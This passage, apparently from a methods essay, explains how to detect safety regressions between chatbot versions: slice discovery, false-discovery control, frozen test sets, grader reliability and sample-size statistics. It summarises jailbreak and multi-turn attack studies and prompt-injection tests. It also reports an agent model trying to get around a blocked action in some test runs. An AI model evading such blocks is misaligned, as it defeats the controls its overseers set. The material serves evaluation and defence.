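Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. One is to list more subgroups in advance and label the test set by them. This showed that a hip-fracture model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. However, the list covers only subgroups its author thought of. Another way is to read through the model's errors, which is how they found the chest-drain problem. This needs no list, but the reader has to notice a pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to show one.

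The last method used a clustering algorithm to group the test images by the model's internal activity, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a person comparing them would probably have seen the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model did badly on degenerative joint disease, but the disease was about as common in the high-error cluster (12%) as in the low-error one (8%).

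### Automated search

When patient records are already in columns, a program can search combinations of characteristics for subgroups on which a model does poorly. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, did this for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. Their method, AFISP, first finds the part of the data on which the model does worst, then looks for short rules that describe the patients in it. The model's c-statistic was 0.986 overall. AFISP returned 13 subgroups with significantly poor results, and the lowest c-statistic was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups involved more than one characteristic, so an audit that took one characteristic at a time would have missed them.

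In a simulation with one planted bad subgroup, AFISP found it in 83% of runs. A slower program that tries every pair of characteristics found it in 95%, a difference that chance could explain. On the hospital data, though, the slower program returned 748 subgroups, many of them overlapping, which is a lot for an expert to review. Neither program can find a group that is missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on patients with HIV but is tested on data that include few or no such patients.

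Images and conversations do not come in columns. Slice-discovery methods first convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and then look for clusters with many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, fit clusters by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction, and j runs over the clusters. If γ is zero, only similarity matters. A larger γ pulls cases with the same kind of mistake, such as missed pneumothoraces, into the same cluster. Domino then suggests a description. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose own embedding fits the remainder best.

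Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems built from photographs, medical images and brain recordings, each with a known slice where the model did badly. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The rare slices in these tests made up 1% to 10% of their class, so they were far more common than crisis messages, which make up 0.05% of traffic. Domino's clustering also did worse than a crude baseline, which sorted cases by true label and prediction, on slices that arise because a model relies on a correlated feature, as with the chest drains. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security.

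In photographs, embeddings from the model under test gave much worse results than embeddings from a separate model. A likely reason, raised in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task. If a failure comes from that kind of variation, such as the way a hospital takes its X-rays, the affected images may not cluster in the network's embedding.

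People can also misread a cluster. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students sets of photographs on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector was at least 20 points less accurate on those photographs than on the object in general. They found that 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% of those from a rival method and 35% of those from randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

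A student's description of a cluster was no more likely to be correct when most of the photographs matched it. When at least 15 of the 20 matched, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all clusters from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Twenty failures on photographs of broccoli on pizza would suggest a weakness even if the detector handles most such photographs well. A discovered slice is therefore only a hypothesis, and to test it a developer has to collect all the cases that fit the description, including the ones the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) sets out to automate this task.

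### Slices for a language model

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for groups of text on which two language models perform differently, which is close to what a developer needs when comparing an old version with a new one. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person who confirms whether particular cases belong to a suspected slice, and tests this approach on detecting toxic text. With either tool, developers still need a list of obvious slices, which for a chatbot are the kind of harm, the language, the user's age, the type of input and the conversation length.

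The type of input can matter as much as the topic. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts to eight models, an older and a newer one from each of four families. Experienced testers had written the prompts to draw out harmful answers. Half combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. The share of attacks that succeeded changed as follows.

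| Old → new model | Text and image | Text only | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 39% → 34% |

From GPT-5's predecessor to GPT-5, the attack success rate rose by 18 percentage points with images and fell by 4 points without them. Ford and colleagues write these changes as "+18%" and "-4%", but these are percentage points, and the rate with images tripled. A developer who tested only text would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer.

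Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and twelve rated the newer ones', so part of the change may come from the raters. The paper's figures for GPT-4o are also inconsistent. One passage gives success rates of 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, which would mean a steep rise on text instead of a small fall. Only the figures in the table match the changes Ford and colleagues report.

Conversation length can matter even more. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models by having a second copy of each play a user who keeps pressing for a harmful answer. Each conversation opened with a request either for specialised medical advice or about building weapons. A safety classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, but 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

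Later in these conversations, the simulated user's messages tended to become milder, but the model's replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that the model was responding to the earlier conversation, including its own concessions, although a mild message can still serve a harmful aim. Two requests and one automatic grader are too few to estimate how often chatbots fail in long conversations, and most users do not push this hard. But the drop is so large that a score for first replies clearly does not show how safe later replies will be.

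For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote 500 questions like those children aged 7 to 11 ask, and put them to 13 models. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, support and suitability for a child. When nothing showed that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Wording that suggested a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and an explicit instruction about the user's age raised them by 1.67. Real children often give no sign of their age, so a developer who tests child safety only with the age stated will get misleadingly high scores.

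Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi. The drop was largest for the smaller models, while several stronger ones scored at least as high in Urdu as in English. In simulated five-turn conversations, quality often declined, mainly because the models fell back on generic refusals and stopped offering emotional support; harmful content did not generally increase. When nothing identified the user as a child, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm included a refusal without adequate guidance. A grader that checks only for forbidden content would pass such answers, so each slice also needs a definition of failure that fits the people in it. Arif and colleagues did not calibrate their automatic scores directly against expert ratings, so the size of these gaps is less certain than their direction.

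### False alarms across many slices

The number of slices grows quickly as categories are combined. Ten kinds of harm, five languages, two types of input and two lengths of conversation make 200 combinations. If an update doesn't change the model's performance on any of them and the developer tests each one at the 5% level, on average 200 × 0.05 = 10 slices will show a statistically significant change by chance.

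The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then has to reach a p-value of 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but also hides many real losses. False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that the test flags. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

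p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

where q is the share of false alarms the developer will accept. It then flags the k slices with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a developer tests 200 slices with q = 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.012. Their limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.002 and 0.0025. The fourth value is below its limit and the fifth is not, so the developer flags four slices if no later value is below its limit. Bonferroni at the 5% level would have flagged one. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and for some forms of overlap between slices. The p-values should come from paired tests of the two versions on the same cases, and a developer who repeats the whole procedure every week needs a further correction.

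Guarding against false alarms makes real patterns harder to detect. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of 115 to 160 questions. They selected suspicious patterns on about half of each set and tested them on the other half. They built one set to contain a strong pattern, and on it the model failed 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. Both the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (with q at 10%) and their own method, which compares real patterns with randomly shuffled ones, detected this easily. Neither method found any patterns on the two public benchmarks.

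An audit that flags nothing is weak evidence that no group does worse, as Repantis and colleagues showed with simulated data. When errors were 5 to 15 percentage points more common in one group, their method confirmed the pattern in fewer than 10% of runs. It needed a gap of 36 to 47 points, depending on the set, to succeed in 80% of runs. An audit of this size would almost certainly miss a self-harm slice whose failure rate rose from 5% to 20%. A developer can reduce the problem by naming a few of the most dangerous slices in advance, giving them many more test cases, and testing them separately so that they do not share a multiple-comparisons correction with 190 harmless ones.

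### Small slices and partial pooling

Ranking slices by raw failure rate is also misleading when some of them are small. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) re-analysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the best and the worst. Rates vary more by chance in small trusts than in large ones, so small trusts tend to fill both ends of such a ranking whatever the quality of their care.

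Suppose that a new version gives bad answers in 3 of the 20 test cases in one slice. The raw rate is 15%. Suppose also that comparable slices fail about 2% of the time. A statistician can express this as a Beta(2, 98) prior, which has the same effect as having already seen 2 failures and 98 successes. Adding the new cases gives an estimate of

(2 + 3) / (100 + 20) = 4.2%.

This is partial pooling. The slice's own data get a weight of 20/120, or one sixth, and the other slices supply the rest. The slice's weight grows as it gains cases. *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* uses the same idea to correct for noise in hospitals that treat few patients.

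The low estimate makes sense if the slice is one of many. A slice with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 0.7% chance of producing three or more failures in 20 cases. Among 200 such slices, one or two will do so by luck.

But this slice may really be failing 15% of the time. The prior assumes that the slice resembles the others, and a dangerous local failure is a case in which it does not. If the developer investigates only slices with an estimate above 5%, pooling would cause them to miss this failure. People in small slices, such as speakers of a less common language, would bear most of this risk.

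The prior should come from similar slices. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients*, for example, allows for the number of patients each hospital treats when it estimates that hospital's effect on mortality. If other self-harm slices fail 10% of the time, a Beta(10, 90) prior is more suitable than one that includes recipes and travel tips, and the estimate becomes 13/120, or 10.8%. Pooling also has less effect as data accumulate. If the true failure rate is 15% and the developer tests 200 cases, about 30 will fail, and even the original prior then gives 32/300, or 10.7%.

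This answers the objection only if the developer then collects those cases. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which of 200 slices to look at first, but they don't justify dismissing three harmful answers to people at risk. In a high-stakes slice, the developer should read all three answers, whatever the estimate, and test more cases of the same kind.

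## Building and keeping a frozen reference set

Once a developer knows which slices are dangerous, it needs a frozen reference set that covers them. Because the cases do not change, harder conversations cannot cause a lower score. The settings, the grader or chance still can, even if the model has not got worse, so the developer also has to keep the settings and grader constant and repeat each case often enough to limit the effect of chance.

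Hospital laboratories have worked this way for decades. Along with the day's patient samples, they measure a control sample from a large stored batch with a known value. If a glucose control that normally reads 100 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 2, reads 107, staff suspect the analyser or its chemicals and hold back the patients' results. They use controls at several levels because an analyser can be accurate at normal glucose and wrong at dangerously low glucose. Before a batch runs out, they measure the next one alongside it to establish the new batch's value.

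Control samples also have a weakness. Manufacturers process them to make them last, and processed blood can react to a new chemical differently from fresh blood. Test cases share this weakness because a stored conversation can differ from what people type today.

Unlike an analyser, a language model can also learn its test. Makers of medical software have the same problem when they test successive updates on the same patients. For software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers who reuse test cases draw them at random from a larger, growing pool. It also recommends that they limit how often they use each case, log who has access, and show the development team only summary results.

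### Writing, running and storing the cases

Rare cases are hard to collect by random sampling. To test GPT-4.5, OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harm, it took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on its automatic moderation system. This method finds real examples quickly, but only of the kind the moderation system already detects. In some of OpenAI's newer tests on self-harm and violence, the model has to infer the danger from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. A developer needs people to write such cases or find them by reading conversations.

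Experts then have to decide which answers are acceptable, preferably in writing, so that a new grader, or the same one a year later, can apply the same standard. OpenAI's detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. More than 170 clinicians supported the work in 2025, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' answers.

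The exact wording of each case also has to stay fixed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports a test that removes the image from questions about an image and measures how often the model answers anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time, whether or not the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single whole number. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 54% of the time with a lenient format and 88.8% with a strict one. The measured regression is therefore about 20 percentage points with the lenient wording and about 55 with the strict wording.

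The same applies to the standing instructions, the amount of reasoning, the tools, the randomness setting and any extra safeguards around the model. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the test. It had published the original scores 19 days earlier.

Because the model's answers vary, the developer should run each case several times. If the model fails a case 10% of the time, a single run has a 10% chance of catching the failure, while ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it at least once. Repeated runs do not replace additional cases. OpenAI notes that a margin of error based only on repeated attempts can be too narrow for a small set, because it leaves out most of the variation between problems.

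The developer should store every answer along with the grader's verdict, so that someone can check whether a drop in score is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, against 94.3% for GPT-5.4. Researchers traced the failures to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies allow such translations. In another case, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 87.8% on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, while its predecessor had scored 97.6%. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression. Besides the failures, someone also has to read a sample of the passes to find harmful answers that the grader wrongly accepted.

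When testing long conversations, a developer has to choose between fixed inputs and realistic ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company's fixed tests are typically very long conversations in which a past model has already behaved badly. They show whether a new model can recover from bad earlier answers, but the new model might never have given those answers. In early 2026, OpenAI added simulated conversations, which avoid this problem because each model creates its own conversation. The inputs are then no longer fixed, but the developer can still freeze the scenarios and the model that plays the user.

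### When clinicians disagree

Expert judgement limits what a mental-health test can measure. The 71% to 77% agreement among the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI means that they reached different verdicts on roughly one answer in four. Some of the agreement would also happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a is 74%. If clinicians reject half of all answers, c is 50% and κ is 0.48. If they reject only a fifth, c is 68% and κ falls to 0.19.

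To see how this affects a comparison, suppose that every answer has a correct verdict and that each clinician independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two clinicians then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 74% when e is about 15%. If an update raised the true rate of bad answers from 5% to 20%, one clinician grading all the answers would reject 18.5% before the update and 29% after it, so a fourfold increase would look like a 57% increase. A majority vote of three clinicians would cut the error rate from 15% to about 6%.

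Voting helps less when clinicians differ in their professional judgment, for example over how soon to suggest a crisis line. A vote then only records which view was more common on the panel. A developer can base pass-or-fail decisions on the cases where the whole panel agrees, and record the spread of opinion on the others. Dropping the contested cases would be a mistake, because a new model may do worst in ambiguous conversations.

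An automatic grader is usually more consistent than a group of clinicians, which helps when comparing two versions. This consistency also explains how a model can score far above 77%. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the October 2025 model scores 97.6% on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot), meaning the grader found no disallowed content in that share of its answers. Clinicians might not approve of as many.

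### Cases chosen because old models failed

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models were almost perfect on OpenAI's Standard set of safety tests, so the set no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI had already added a harder "Challenging" set for earlier models. Its main published safety tests, the Production Benchmarks, consist of multi-turn conversations in several languages that resemble difficult real traffic. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Outsiders know little else about these benchmarks, and the software developer Simon Willison complained in 2025 about "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of the categories.

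A reference set built from the old model's failures is good for checking whether known problems have been fixed, but it favours the new model. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 100 out of 1,000 crisis conversations, with 40 failures in common. The two models fail equally often, but on a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%. The test leaves out the 60 conversations that only the new model mishandles.

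An unchanged model can appear to improve on cases it previously failed, because it may get some of them right on the next run. The developer should therefore discard the results used to select the cases and run the old model on those cases again.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra shows how large the gap between old and new models can get. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says it expected those models to score low. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.5 successfully refused 11.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. Astra probably is more robust, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra also did better against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. But the gap of more than 90 points between Sol and Astra does not measure how much more robust Astra is, because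 a set written to beat its predecessors contains few of the attacks that work only on Astra. In Mitra's experiments on Gemma, prompts developed against one generation seldom worked on another, which suggests that such attacks may well exist.

Selection may also have exaggerated the gains from the October 2025 update to GPT-5, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to draw out bad answers. On the mental-health test, the share of inadequate answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, compared with an estimated reduction of 65% in real conversations. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in real use. For self-harm, they were 61% and 65%, so selection does not always inflate the result. The test cases also differed from the real conversations in other ways.

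The remedy is to add cases that the old model handles well. In the example with 1,000 conversations, the developer could add a random sample of 200 from the 900 that the old model got right. The new model mishandles 60 of those 900, or 6.7%, so about 13 of the added cases should fail. The developer then scores the two parts separately and weights them by their share of the original collection:

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 6.7% = 10%.

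This matches the old model's failure rate, as it should. Adding extra cases that the old model passes only narrowly, say in seven runs out of ten, also helps because compression tends to break weak refusals first. Scoring these cases separately keeps the random sample representative of all the cases the old model handled well.

OpenAI did the opposite with a jailbreak test in 2025. Because scores were already near the top, it removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. This made the test better at separating the existing models, but it also removed the cases where a failure would clearly have been new.

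How a developer scores past failures also matters. OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users reported a factual error, and measures both whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any error at all. The second measure can also detect new errors, which the first would miss.

### Saturation

A set is saturated when good models all score about the same on it. This can happen well below 100%, because inconsistent grading can limit scores. Seven successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to Astra, scored between 94.4 and 96.3 on HealthBench Consensus, a version of HealthBench, but between 39.6 and 64.7 on the newer HealthBench Professional. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

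A developer who introduces a harder set should first run the old and new sets on the same models, as laboratories do with control samples. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it published scores on the Standard set and the Production Benchmarks side by side. For mental health, readers can assemble a partial overlap from two publications. The fixed conversations are in OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2, and the simulated ones are in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

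| Topic and test (higher is better) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health, fixed | 68.4% | 91.5% | +23.1 |
| Mental health, simulated | 75.3% | 97.5% | +22.2 |
| Emotional reliance, fixed | 78.5% | 95.5% | +17.0 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated | 85.7% | 95.3% | +9.6 |
| Self-harm, fixed | 93.7% | 96.3% | +2.6 |
| Self-harm, simulated | 90.4% | 95.5% | +5.1 |

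GPT-5.2 was safer on all three topics in both kinds of test, but no constant converts one score into the other. GPT-5.1 did 7 points better in the simulated mental-health conversations than in the fixed ones, but 3 points worse in the simulated self-harm conversations. One reason is that the fixed test grades only the final answer, while the simulated test grades every message from the model.

A saturated set is still worth running because it can show a loss, even though it cannot show much improvement. If a score falls from 99.5% to 97%, the failure rate has risen sixfold.

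### Leakage and tuning

Test cases can leak into training data, directly or as close copies. The usual sign is a much higher score on old cases than on new ones of the same kind. OpenAI has two tests of whether models can exploit software flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on the one built from older, publicly known flaws, and at most 5.5% on the one built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI thinks exposure to the older flaws may have inflated the first score, but the newer test may also be harder. Testing an older model that could not have seen either set would help separate the two explanations.

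Sometimes the overlap between training and test data is deliberate. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.7% on a test of malicious instructions hidden in emails, up from 57.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI points out that the test cases came from the same data as the training examples, so the score does not measure how well the model would handle new kinds of attack.

To prevent leakage, a developer can restrict access to the test cases, search the training data for copies of them, and write some cases only after training has ended. OpenAI wrote cases after training to test whether agents respect a blocked action. New cases also help when a model behaves better because it recognises a familiar test.

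A developer can overfit to a reference set without training on it, by using it to choose between candidate models. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on the same 300 cases, and each has a true success rate of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 93% by luck. A lower score on cases that played no part in the choice is a sign of this overfitting.

This is why a developer needs two sets, a working set for everyday decisions and a sealed one for the final check. Keeping a set sealed conflicts with the need to read the model's dangerous answers, because whoever reads them will want to fix the problem. A reasonable compromise is to move any case the team has studied into the working set and add a new case to the sealed set in its place.

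### New policies and graders

The same model can score very differently on two editions of a test. The table compares two pairs of OpenAI publications. The "August" and "October" models are the 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, and "illicit" means requests for help with nonviolent wrongdoing.

| Model and category | Earlier publication | Later publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August, emotional reliance | 50.7% (Oct 2025) | 68.8% (Nov 2025) |
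| August, self-harm intent | 87.4% (Oct 2025) | 89.3% (Nov 2025) |
| October, self-harm intent | 93.3% (Oct 2025) | 89.3% (Nov 2025) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, illicit | 83.7% (Mar 2026) | 99.0% (Apr 2026) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, illicit | 92.3% (Mar 2026) | 99.3% (Apr 2026) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, illicit | 100% (Mar 2026) | 100% (Apr 2026) |

Some of the differences between models changed too. According to the October figures, the update had improved answers about self-harm intent by 5.9 points, but in the November figures the two models had the same score. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 7.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 on illicit requests, an improvement OpenAI called statistically significant. By April the gap was 0.7 points.

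OpenAI does not explain these particular changes. The policy, the grader or the cases may have changed, and some of the models may have been newer versions under the same name. GPT-5.4's scores in all nine categories are identical in the March and April publications, but most scores for the older models changed. This suggests that OpenAI recalculated some scores and carried others over. If so, the scores within a single table may not all come from the same test.

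OpenAI warns against comparing scores across publications because of changes like these. In July 2026, it also merged its tests for hate and harassment and renamed another category, so a chart of a category's scores over time may reflect changes in the test.

Developers can fix this by giving every policy, grader and case list a version number and, whenever one changes, scoring recent models with both the old and new versions. OpenAI did this in September 2026 for its test of whether agents respect a blocked action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one, while Astra made no attempts on either. If only the policy or grader has changed, the developer can regrade stored answers. If the cases have changed, the old model has to answer the new ones, so the developer needs to keep an exact copy of it that still runs.

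Graders need their own control samples. A developer can keep a few hundred answers with expert verdicts and test every new grader on them before using it. Someone needs to read the disagreements, because the grader may be right. OpenAI's fact-checking grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When researchers examined the rest, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans had.

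### New kinds of request

A frozen set covers only the dangers its makers considered when they built it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its baseline safety tests did not include mental-health emergencies or emotional reliance. OpenAI wrote at the time that such situations were important but hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. In October, OpenAI ran new tests for both on the August model, which scored 27.3% on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance. The scores are low partly because OpenAI built the tests around its models' failures. Still, the earlier tests could not have shown the problem, because none of them covered it.

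A reference set is going out of date when a growing share of real conversations resemble nothing in it. A developer can look for such conversations by comparing embeddings of recent conversations with those of the test cases, and by reading user complaints. The developer can then add new cases in dated batches, for example every three months, and leave the earlier batches unchanged. Each batch needs its own score, because if the developer averages the scores, adding harder cases will make an unchanged model look worse.

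## Comparing two versions when failures are few

Suppose a new version makes no mistakes on the 300 self-harm cases in a frozen reference set. Its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure. In general, after n cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

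(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases of some kind takes 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The bound assumes the grader catches every bad answer. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound for 300 cases is 1.25%. The bound also assumes the cases are independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, a model that mishandles one wording may mishandle all ten. At worst, the 300 cases count as only 30, and the bound is 10%.

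The same problem arises when a developer repeats a test on a few examples. OpenAI checked a monitor for misbehaving coding agents on 21 transcripts of serious misbehaviour, running it ten times on each. The monitor flagged the misbehaviour in about 205 of the 210 runs (97.6%). Those runs are evidence about only 21 transcripts, and even if the monitor had flagged all 21 every time, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 14%.

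The bound also applies only to cases like those in the set. A few days after publishing its results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes more cases than bounding the failure rate of one, because chance affects both scores. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, and each answers its own separate sample, the number of cases needed per version is roughly

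n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from asking for 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per version. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is also a doubling, takes about 23,500 cases per version. Large changes take far fewer cases to detect. The crisis example at the start, where bad answers rose from 5% to 20%, needs just over 70 crisis conversations per version.

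### Pairing the answers

A frozen set allows a better comparison because both versions answer the same cases. Suppose each version fails 50 of 1,000 cases, as follows.

| | New version acceptable | New version bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version acceptable | 920 | 30 |
| Old version bad | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy is 95% for both versions. The 940 cases on which they agree cannot show which one is better. The evidence is in the 30 new failures and the 30 fixes. If the update made no difference, a case that changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how surprising the observed split would be. With b new failures and c fixes, where c is the smaller number, the exact two-sided p-value is

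p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. An even split of 30 and 30 is no evidence of a change in either direction (the formula then exceeds 1, and p is simply 1).

Now suppose the developer had chosen self-harm beforehand as a slice to test separately, and that this slice contains 12 of the new failures and only one of the fixes. The p-value for the slice is 2 × (1 + 13) / 8,192, or about 0.003. The new version has almost certainly got worse on self-harm, but the overall result hid this because there were 29 fixes and only 18 new failures elsewhere. If the developer had instead searched 50 slices with no real change for the worst one, the chance of finding a result this extreme would have been up to 16%.

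Pairing helps more when the two versions fail on the same cases. If the new version fails wherever the old one did, plus on another 1% of cases, the developer needs about 790 cases to detect the rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the developer again needs about 2,300, although both versions can be tested on the same cases.

Some new failures will appear even after a harmless change. At the rates Kaya found for 8-bit copies, 1,000 cases would produce 30 to 100 changed verdicts, split about evenly between new failures and fixes. Thirty new failures are therefore not a warning by themselves, but they would be if there were only five fixes.

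When a developer runs each case several times, McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The developer can instead calculate each version's failure rate on every case, subtract one from the other, and average the differences. The developer then reverses the sign of each difference at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. This method treats each case as one unit of evidence. Treating each run as a separate case would overstate the evidence, because m runs on each of n cases provide only about as much evidence as nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. With 100 cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 180 independent cases.

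### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

A significance test assumes that nothing has changed and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. Small tests seldom provide enough evidence to reject it. With five cases, McNemar's test cannot reach the 5% level, because even five new failures and no fixes give a p-value of 0.0625. If a developer releases any version without a "significant" decline, a smaller test makes release easier, and with only these five cases the developer would approve every version, including one that failed them all.

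Non-inferiority testing reverses the starting assumption. Before the comparison, the developer declares the largest acceptable loss, called the non-inferiority margin. The test then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the data have to show otherwise. In practice, the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the increase in the failure rate and checks that its upper end is below the margin. For paired answers, a rough interval is

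(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

In the example with 30 new failures and 30 fixes among 1,000 cases, the interval runs from −1.5 to +1.5 percentage points. Although the two versions have identical scores, the new one passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1 point. Failing means that 1,000 cases were too few to rule out a drop of more than 1 point, not that the new version is worse.

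If the two versions are in fact equally good and disagree on a share ψ of the cases, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing with margin Δ is about

n = 7.84 × ψ / Δ².

If the two versions disagree on 2% of cases, the comparison needs about 1,600 cases for a margin of 1 percentage point and about 6,300 for a margin of half a point. A chatbot developer can commission more test conversations to reach these numbers, so it is limited mostly by money and experts' time, whereas a hospital can't increase the number of cancer cases available for a study.

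Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm. The breast-screening study by Warren and colleagues allowed a loss of 5 points from a sensitivity of about 49%. Applied to a self-harm slice with a 1.3% failure rate, the same margin would let the rate rise to 6.3%, nearly five times as many bad answers. One way to choose a margin is to work out how many people the extra failures would affect. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and the test cases resemble them, a loss of 1 point means five more bad answers per million messages.

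A very large test can also detect a loss that is statistically significant but small enough to accept. With 60 new failures and 30 fixes among 20,000 cases, the failure rate rises by between 0.06 and 0.24 percentage points, so the new version is measurably worse but well within a half-point margin.

### The GPT-5.5 scores

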